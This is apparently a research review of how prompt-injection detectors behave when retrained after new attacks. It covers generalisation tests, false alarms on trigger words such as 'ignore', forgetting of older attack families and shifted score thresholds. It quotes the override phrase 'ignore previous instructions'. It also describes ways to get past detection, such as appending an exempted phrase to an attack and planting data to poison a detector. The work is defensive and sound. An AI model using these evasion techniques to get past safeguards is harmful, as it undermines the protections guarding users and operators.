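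The test was also easier than ordinary use. When Nayan and colleagues mixed attacks into streams of harmless messages, AdvGuard caught 91.1% to 100% of the attacks. By default, its network classifier needs about 30 related messages to run, and the system doesn't cover attacks that arrive in documents or tool responses, so a single email carrying an indirect injection would never reach the classifier. A separate stage scores individual messages, and in one comparison it caught 69% of attacks by itself.

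### New applications and new benchmarks

Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AlignSentinel*, tested a prompt injection detector on applications missing from its training data. The detector uses the main model's attention between an input and a higher-priority instruction, such as the system prompt when the input is a user's message, or the user's request when the input is a tool response. It sorts inputs into those that conflict with the higher-priority instruction, those that contain compatible instructions, and those that contain no instructions. For example, a grammar tool's advice to use the active voice is a compatible instruction.

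Jia and colleagues trained the detector on agents for coding, entertainment, shopping and teaching, then tested it on agents for language, messaging, social media and the web. They also repeated the test with the two groups swapped. With Qwen3-8B as the main model, the better of two versions missed at most 1% of attacks and raised almost no false alarms.

This changed the application but not the attack family. GPT-4o generated the whole benchmark, including the harmless examples, using the same procedure for every application. The direct injections always contradicted a constraint in the system prompt, and the indirect ones always diverted the model from the user's request. The detector may therefore have learned to recognize how GPT-4o writes such conflicts.

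A second test used IHEval, a benchmark from another team. It is closer to a held-out-dataset test, and more convincing than the test across applications, because both the attacks and the harmless examples came from a new source. The better version of AlignSentinel made almost no errors on the indirect injections. It missed 4% to 10% of the direct ones, depending on the main model, with a false-positive rate of up to 6%. Jia and colleagues think the difference in system prompts is responsible, since those in IHEval often consist of a single rule, such as a ban on commas, while their own describe an agent with several rules.

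### Attention in long tool outputs

Detectors that read a model's attention don't always catch unfamiliar attacks. *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kawasaki and Lee, 2026) tested Attention Tracker on AgentDojo, where the injections are inside the data that an agent retrieves with its tools. Attention Tracker was presented as working across datasets without retraining, but on AgentDojo it was close to chance with most of the models tested.

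Attention Tracker calculates a focus score for each attention component it monitors:

F = A(I) / (A(I) + A(D))

A(I) is the attention from the model's last token to the user's instruction, and A(D) is its attention to the data. A low score suggests that something in the data has drawn attention away from the instruction. Suppose a short, harmless document gives A(I) = 0.30 and A(D) = 0.10, for a score of 0.75. A harmless list of bank transactions might draw more attention simply because it is long, giving A(I) = 0.10 and A(D) = 0.40, for a score of 0.20, which would look like an attack.

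Kawasaki and Lee found that long, structured tool outputs break the method's assumptions. Their detector, AttnDA, replaces the plain average of selected components with a weighted sum of all components. A component gets a large weight if its score differs a lot between attacks and harmless texts and varies little within each group.

They compared the two methods on deepset, AgentDojo, InjecAgent and LLMail-Inject, including tests where the training and test data came from different datasets. AttnDA improved detection on the agent benchmarks, but transfer to AgentDojo remained difficult with every classifier they tried. They recommend AttnDA if training data from the intended application is available. A developer wouldn't have such data for a new application or, usually, for a newly disclosed attack.

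A more flexible version of AttnDA, which also modelled how the components vary together, did worse even on familiar data and did no better than chance on other datasets. This is consistent with Fomin's evidence, because a flexible classifier has more ways to learn the peculiarities of its training data.

The datasets were small. Kawasaki and Lee used 51 examples from AgentDojo, and their version of InjecAgent had 992 attacks but 16 harmless examples. For LLMail-Inject, they had a language model rewrite each of 272 attack emails without the injection. Pairing each attack with a harmless version makes it harder for a classifier to succeed by recognising an email's topic or source.

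### Why the results disagree

The studies differ in several ways at once.

| Test | Do the attacks share a goal? | Source of harmless test examples | What the detector reads | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fomin, held-out datasets | No | New source | Hidden states | AUC falls from 0.996 to 0.912 |
| Akinrele and Gowda, new test sets | No | New source | Text | Large drops, and rankings change |
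| Nayan and colleagues, held-out families | Yes, leaking the system prompt | Same pool as training | Links between messages | 99.98% caught |
| Jia and colleagues, new applications | Mostly, defying a higher instruction | Same generator as training | Attention | Almost no errors |
| Jia and colleagues, IHEval | Mostly, defying a higher instruction | New source | Attention | Better version missed 0% to 10% |
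| Kawasaki and Lee, other datasets | No | New source | Attention | Transfer to AgentDojo remains difficult |

Access to the model's internals alone can't explain the disagreement, because Fomin, Jia and colleagues, and Kawasaki and Lee all used internal signals and got very different results. Access to the instruction that an attack would override may matter more. In tests on familiar applications, AlignSentinel missed at most 1% of direct injections, while a text classifier that Jia and colleagues trained on the same data missed between 0% and 72%, depending on the application. But Attention Tracker also uses the user's instruction, and it failed on AgentDojo.

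The source of the harmless examples is a more likely explanation. In both tests with almost perfect results, the harmless examples came from the same source as those used in training. The false alarms on Enron show how badly a classifier can do on harmless text from a different source. IHEval is the exception, which suggests that harmless text from a new source makes errors more likely but not inevitable.

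An update probably also helps more with new attacks that share a goal with those in the training data. A detector that has learned to recognise attempts to extract a system prompt can recognise other ways of trying, but that training helps less when the next attack aims to forward an email. In the study of whole categories, detection of harmful requests declined most when related examples were missing from training, perhaps because those requests have little in common with injections.

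None of the studies changed one of these factors while holding the others fixed, so the separate effect of each factor is unknown. Nayan and colleagues could start by repeating their test with harmless conversations from a collection not used in training. If the false-positive rate stayed at zero, a shared source of harmless text would probably not explain their result.

Most of these figures are also for attacks written in advance. Attackers who adapt to a known defence do much better. Fomin cites a 2025 study in which Nasr and colleagues got past twelve recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection.

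## What can a classifier update make worse?

Retraining a classifier on a newly disclosed attack can make it flag more harmless text and miss older attacks it used to catch. It can also shift the scores, so a customer's threshold no longer suits the new version. Mislabelled or planted training examples can damage a classifier in ways its usual tests don't reveal.

### False alarms when attacks are rare

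Attacks make up a tiny share of most applications' traffic, so even a low false-positive rate produces many false alarms. The share of alarms that are real is

P = dA / (dA + fH)

where A is the number of attacks, H is the number of harmless inputs, d is the detection rate and f is the false-positive rate. The table applies this to 1,000,000 inputs, of which 100 are attacks.

| Detection rate | False-positive rate | Attacks caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
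|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 90 | 1,000 | 8.3% |
| 95% | 0.2% | 95 | 2,000 | 4.5% |

Suppose the second row describes the current version of a detector and the third row an update. On a test set with equal numbers of attacks and harmless texts, the update would raise accuracy from about 95.0% to 97.4%. But in real traffic, it would catch five more attacks and raise 1,000 more false alarms, or 200 for each extra attack caught. If a person spends two minutes on each alarm, that is 33 more hours of work. This might be worthwhile for an assistant that can email a company's files to strangers, but not for a bookshop's chatbot whose worst failure is a harmless, off-topic reply.

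In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) did a similar calculation for a DeBERTa classifier they had trained to detect prompt injections. Its F1 score on ordinary test data was 0.988. If one in every ten inputs were an attack, 89% of its alarms would be real, but if one in every 1,000 were, only 7% would be.

A developer needs far more than 1,000 harmless texts to notice a change like the one in the table, because on 1,000 texts the current version would raise about one false alarm and the updated version about two.

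### NotInject and the word "ignore"

The harmless text also has to include examples that the detector is likely to misclassify. A classifier trained on many override attacks may learn to treat the word "ignore" on its own as a sign of attack, and then flag a programmer's question about whether to ignore a warning. *InjecGuard* (Li and Liu, 2024) introduced a test called NotInject to measure such false positives.

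They ranked words by how often they appear in harmless prompts and in attacks, then calculated

Δr(w) = R_b(w) − R_m(w)

where R_b is a word's rank in harmless text and R_m its rank in attacks. A word that ranks 3,000th in harmless text and 50th in attacks gets 2,950, so it is a likely trigger. A language model and three people with security expertise removed unsuitable words, which left 113. GPT-4o-mini then wrote harmless sentences containing one, two or three of these words, 113 of each kind, and people checked the results. The finished test has 339 prompts, all of them harmless.

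Li and Liu ran nine detectors on NotInject and on two collections of prompt injections. The last column averages the two collections.

| Detector | NotInject prompts flagged | Injections caught |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard (first version) | 99.1% | 97.1% |
| Deepset's classifier | 94.7% | 91.5% |
| Fmops' classifier | 94.4% | 93.5% |
| Protect AI's second version | 43.4% | 48.6% |
| Llama-2-chat as a judge | 23.6% | 31.1% |
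| GPT-4o as a judge | 13.3% | 79.1% |
| InjecGuard | 12.7% | 77.4% |
| Lakera Guard | 12.4% | 53.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.3% | 28.3% |

The first Prompt Guard let through only three of the 339 harmless prompts in NotInject. Li and Liu compare NotInject scores with random guessing, which would get half the prompts right, but a detector that never flagged anything would get a perfect score. Llama Guard 3 scored close to perfect, yet it missed nearly three quarters of the injections. A NotInject score is therefore useful only alongside a detection rate.

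### A training change that targets trigger words

The results from each stage of training InjecGuard, Li and Liu's classifier, show how an update can go wrong. They began with public datasets of harmless prompts, injections and some jailbreaks. Few of the attacks used formats such as tables and log files, so Li and Liu added 435 generated injections in 17 formats.

Li and Liu then used a method they call Mitigating Over-defense for Free. They fed every token in the model's vocabulary to the trained classifier, one at a time. A single token can't be an attack, so any that the classifier flagged revealed a bias. They used GPT-4o-mini to generate 1,000 harmless sentences containing these tokens, then trained a new classifier from scratch on the original data and the new sentences. For comparison, they also fine-tuned the existing classifier on the new sentences.

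| Stage | NotInject prompts flagged | Other harmless prompts flagged | Injections caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public datasets | 24.8% | 21.5% | 70.2% |
| With 435 more injections | 35.7% | 18.6% | 76.0% |
| Then fine-tuned on harmless sentences | 31.9% | 17.9% | 74.8% |
| Retrained from scratch on everything | 12.7% | 14.3% | 77.4% |

Adding the 435 injections resembles an ordinary update after a disclosure. They made up under 1% of the final training data, yet they raised the false alarm rate on NotInject by 11 percentage points. False alarms on other harmless prompts fell, so a developer who measured false alarms only on those prompts would have thought the update had improved both error rates.

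Training on more generated sentences reduced false alarms but made the classifier miss more injections. With 500 sentences, it caught 80.6% of injections and flagged 25.4% of the NotInject prompts. With 2,000, it caught 71.1% and flagged 7.4%. Li and Liu chose 1,000 because it gave the best average on the same benchmarks they used to report their results. They also used the same instructions to generate the training sentences and the NotInject prompts, so the test probably overstates how much the method would help with real users' messages.

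Results from later years are mixed. In 2025, Wu and Maslowski's single judges flagged between 0.9% and 41.5% of the prompts in NotInject. In 2026, Munirathinam's alignment detector added ten false alarms, all on requests that pair a verb like "show" with a word like "instructions", such as "show me the instructions for a chemistry demonstration". In Biswas's tests that year, both sizes of Prompt Guard 2 flagged under 20% of the harmless prompts with trigger words, compared with 99.1% for the first version, but they missed more than half of the direct injections.

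Classifiers of harmful content have a similar weakness. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) fed a prompt to several of them a little at a time and recorded how the classification changed. In one example, the classification depended largely on the phrase "credit card details", and moving that phrase elsewhere in the sentence could reverse it.

### Harmless examples that fix only the test

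The usual remedy for such false alarms is to add hard negatives, harmless examples that resemble attacks. Shire and Kim found that adding them can fix the false alarms in a developer's test but leave false alarms on real messages almost unchanged.

Researchers tested classifiers on two sets of harmless prompts about subjects such as security and system prompts: 600 they wrote themselves and 872 they chose by topic from public collections of conversations and instructions. They then trained each classifier five times with and without 419 extra hard negatives, which were similar to the prompts they had written.

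| Harmless prompts flagged | DeBERTa, before | DeBERTa, after | DistilBERT, before | DistilBERT, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written for the test | 48.1% | 0.1% | 48.4% | 1.2% |
| From public collections | 31.4% | 31.0% | 46.1% | 39.0% |

The classifiers learned to recognise the researchers' own style of harmless prompt. Increasing the hard negatives from 100 to 419 made no consistent difference on the public prompts. Shire and Kim didn't try adding hard negatives from public collections, which might have worked better. The rates are much higher than ordinary users would see, since every prompt was on a difficult topic. The same DeBERTa classifier flagged only 1.2% of ordinary harmless prompts.

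A higher threshold wouldn't have solved the problem. In one training run, DeBERTa scored 32% of these difficult prompts at 0.9 or higher. Even with the best threshold for each run that kept the F1 score on the ordinary test at 0.95 or higher, it flagged an average of 22.6% of the public prompts. DeBERTa flagged 59% of prompts with an explicit instruction, such as a request to act as some character, and 25% of the others.

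A release gate that relies on hard negatives written by the developer could therefore let through an update that does little for customers. A better test would use harmless messages from the application, especially those customers reported as wrongly blocked.

### Corrections in service

Suppliers have had to correct this kind of error after release. In March 2026, the security company CrowdStrike updated its detector of malicious prompts. In the changelog entry, Lapine reports fewer false positives on prompts with words associated with injection, "such as ignore". The update also improved detection of attacks disguised with emojis, separators and invisible characters. The entry gives no error rates, so customers can't tell from it how large either improvement was. Anthropic's new classifier for Fable 5 flagged more harmless coding requests, and the company didn't publish the size of that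 increase either.

Retraining takes time, so a supplier may also let customers suppress false alarms themselves. On 28 September 2026, Google Cloud released a preview of exclusion rules for Model Armor. Customers can list words and phrases, or write regular expressions, to reduce false alarms from its injection and jailbreak filter. Each rule belongs to one template, a saved set of filter settings, so a company can exempt a phrase in one application without exempting it everywhere.

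Unlike a signature, which can only add flags, an exclusion rule can only remove them, including correct ones. Suppose a company's security newsletter often quotes "ignore previous instructions", and an administrator exempts the phrase to stop the false alarms. An outsider's email that uses the phrase as a real command may now get through too.

The size of the gap depends on what the rule exempts. If the detector ignores only the phrase, it can still flag the rest of the email. If it exempts any text containing the phrase, an attacker who learns the phrase can add it to an unrelated attack to get past the detector. A rule that exempts the phrase only in emails from the newsletter's verified address would be safer.

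An administrator can test an exemption rule by adding the exempted phrase to known attacks and counting how many the detector still flags. The test is worth repeating after each update, because the new version may no longer make the mistakes the rule was written for, and an outdated rule would keep suppressing correct alarms.

### Forgetting older attacks

A neural network uses the same weights to recognise many kinds of attack. If a developer trains it further on one new family, the weights move to suit that family, and nothing in the new data keeps them suitable for the old ones. Researchers call a severe loss of this kind catastrophic forgetting. McCloskey and Cohen first reported it in 1989, according to *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* (2026), which lists three types of remedy:

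- penalise changes to the weights that matter most for older attacks;
- replay, which mixes some old examples into the new training data;
- give each new task its own weights, which can make the detector slower.

All three involve a compromise, because a model that preserves too much of its old behaviour can't learn the new attack.

Measurements of forgetting in injection detectors are hard to find. The closest are in *COPA*, which trained several defences on nine variants of prompt injection in turn. It measured forgetting as backward transfer:

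B = [(m_T,1 − m_1,1) + … + (m_T,T−1 − m_T−1,T−1)] / (T − 1)

Here m_j,j is the share of variant j attacks that the defence stopped just after training on that variant, m_T,j is the share it stopped at the end, and T is the number of variants. A negative result means the defence got worse at stopping earlier attacks.

Both detectors in the comparison, Llama Guard and DataSentinel, had negative backward transfer, meaning they did worse on earlier attack variants after being updated. *COPA* reports that its own method scored 0.028, 0.119 above the strongest baseline. If that baseline was Llama Guard, which had the lowest attack success rate of the baselines, Llama Guard lost about nine percentage points on earlier variants. Backward transfer doesn't count false alarms, so a detector that learned to flag everything would show no loss.

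The paper's own method retrains the main model, so its results on replay may not apply to a detector. The method stores 60 pairs of safe and unsafe responses and most often replays those the model handles worst. Replaying stored examples at random instead reduced backward transfer to 0.003 and raised the attack success rate from 3.5% to 16.3%.

Similar evidence comes from detectors of AI-generated images. *Generalized Design Choices for Deepfake Detectors* (2025) found that a detector updated only on images from new generators became much worse at recognising images from older ones. Replaying even very few old examples during the update prevented most of the loss. This is encouraging for injection detectors, but a few examples may represent an attack family less well than they represent an image generator, because attackers can reword their attacks.

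Training a new classifier from scratch on all the data keeps old examples from dropping out, if the developer has saved them. It can still lower detection of an old attack family if the new data outweigh that family's examples or if new harmless examples resemble them. In the earlier word-weight example, adding harmless office emails lowered the score of "ignore previous instructions" from 0.82 to 0.71.

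### Regression tests for each family

A release gate that checks only the overall detection rate can miss forgetting. The table shows an invented update tested on 1,000 old attacks.

| Family | Attacks in test | Caught by old version | Caught by new version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit cancellation | 800 | 760 (95%) | 784 (98%) |
| Replacement persona | 150 | 120 (80%) | 123 (82%) |
| Encoded instructions | 50 | 40 (80%) | 15 (30%) |
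| All | 1,000 | 920 (92.0%) | 922 (92.2%) |

An update can slightly raise the overall detection rate while the detector loses most of its ability to catch encoded instructions. This loss matters even though encoded instructions are a small share of the test set, because an attacker who discovers it will send more of them.

A regression test for each family would stop this release, but the more families a developer tests, the more likely a harmless update is to fail at least one test. If each of 20 independent tests has a 5% chance of failing a harmless update, at least one will fail it 64% of the time. The developer can lower this rate by using more examples of each family and by retesting any failed family on new examples.

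### When 0.8 no longer means 0.8

Retraining can also change a detector's scores without much changing which texts score highest. One cause is a different share of attacks in the training data. A classifier trained on a higher share of attacks tends to give every input a higher score. Attacks make up about 20% of InjecGuard's training set and 53% of Shire and Kim's.

Suppose a developer raises the share of attacks in the training data from 20% to 50% and changes nothing else. The odds of attack in the data rise from 1:4 to 1:1, so a well-calibrated classifier's odds for every input also rise fourfold. An input that used to score 0.70 had odds of 0.70/0.30 = 2.33. Its odds are now 9.33, which is a score of 0.90. A customer with a threshold of 0.8 would now block this input, even though the classifier has learned nothing new about it.

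Some developers deliberately change the share of attacks in the training data. *Can Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks Be Detected and Removed?* (2025) found that classifiers trained on indirect injections detected them well but flagged too many harmless documents. It considered training with fewer attacks, but concluded that this wasn't an ideal solution by itself.

Retraining a classifier can change its scores even if the data stay the same. Shire and Kim trained DeBERTa five times, changing only the random seed, and chose the threshold with the best F1 score for each classifier. The thresholds were 0.01, 0.108, 0.152, 0.444 and 0.904. The five classifiers were about equally accurate on the ordinary test, because F1 hardly changed over a wide range of thresholds. A change in scores does more damage when many of them lie near the threshold. Kale and Vishwanath's retrained probe ranked attacks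 better than the original in new applications but caught far fewer of them at the default threshold.

A developer can test whether an update has shifted a classifier's scores by running the old and new versions on the same large set of harmless texts and finding, for each version, the score that only 0.1% of the texts exceed. If that score rises from 0.62 to 0.81, a customer who keeps a threshold of 0.7 will get more false alarms than before. The developer can rescale the new scores to match the old false-positive rates, or tell customers which threshold to use. However, rescaling can't correct a poor ranking. When Shire and Kim rescaled their classifiers' scores, the calibration error roughly halved, but the classifiers flagged exactly the same share of difficult harmless prompts at a threshold of 0.5.

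### Mislabelled and planted examples

New training data can contain labelling errors. Attacks labelled as harmless teach the classifier to let similar attacks through, and harmless prompts labelled as attacks cause false alarms. HiddenLayer's *Evaluating Prompt Injection Datasets* (2025) reviewed public datasets and advised against using several. One has 535,000 prompts, but many of those labelled as harmless may not be harmless. Other datasets label requests for toxic or politically biased text as attacks even if they contain no attack technique.

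A classifier can also learn the wrong pattern from correctly labeled data. Many prompts in one large dataset came from a contest in which people tried to make a model print a particular boast. HiddenLayer warns that developers who rely on these prompts will get a classifier that detects that boast rather than prompt injection in general. HiddenLayer sells a competing detector and presents its ratings of the datasets as professional opinion, but anyone can inspect the datasets.

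The basic check is for a second person to label a sample without seeing the first labels. Shire and Kim did this for 200 of their difficult harmless prompts, and the two people disagreed about only one, or 0.5%. That is reassuring for a test where classifiers flag 31% of the prompts, but not for a target of 0.1%. As a rule of thumb, if a sample of n labels contains no errors, the true error rate is probably below 3/n, so showing that fewer than 0.1% of labels are wrong would take about 3,000 labels with no errors.

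Planted examples are harder to find because the attacker can make them look ordinary. Someone might publish a dataset in which a rare phrase appears only in text labelled harmless, so that the classifier learns to treat the phrase as a sign of harmless text. A normal test set wouldn't contain the phrase, so the classifier's detection rate on it would stay the same. Developers can train the classifier with and without each new source of data, then compare the two versions on every attack family. They can also look for words that sharply lower the classifier's score when added to known attacks, which is the reverse of Li and Liu's search for words that raise it.

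Replaying old examples gives an attacker more ways to interfere with an update. *Catastrophic Learning* (2026) describes attacks that plant data in one update to interfere with later ones, and *Amnesia* (2026) describes attacks on the selection of old examples for replay. Both papers are about machine learning in general, not injection detectors. A developer who stores old examples for replay should still control who can change them and keep a separate copy for regression tests.

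### Running two versions

When a new version runs in shadow mode, as at Cisco, the most useful inputs are those on which it disagrees with the old one. A sample of texts flagged only by the new version will reveal new kinds of false alarm. Texts flagged only by the old version may be false alarms that the update has fixed or attacks that the new version misses, so someone has to read them.

Live traffic is a poor test of forgetting because attacks are rare. If one input in a million is an encoded instruction, a week of shadow mode on 20,000 inputs a day will probably include none, so regression tests on stored attacks are still necessary.

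Customers can protect themselves by pinning, which means staying on a fixed version until they have tested the next one on their own data. Pinning lengthens the coverage lag, and Model Armor customers on the default setting already waited 116 days for version 3. CrowdStrike applied its March update automatically.

A customer who can run both versions could block an input if either one flags it. This keeps all the old version's detections and adds the new ones, but it also combines their false alarms. With the false-positive rates of 0.1% and 0.2% from the earlier example, the two together would raise between 2,000 and 3,000 false alarms per million inputs.
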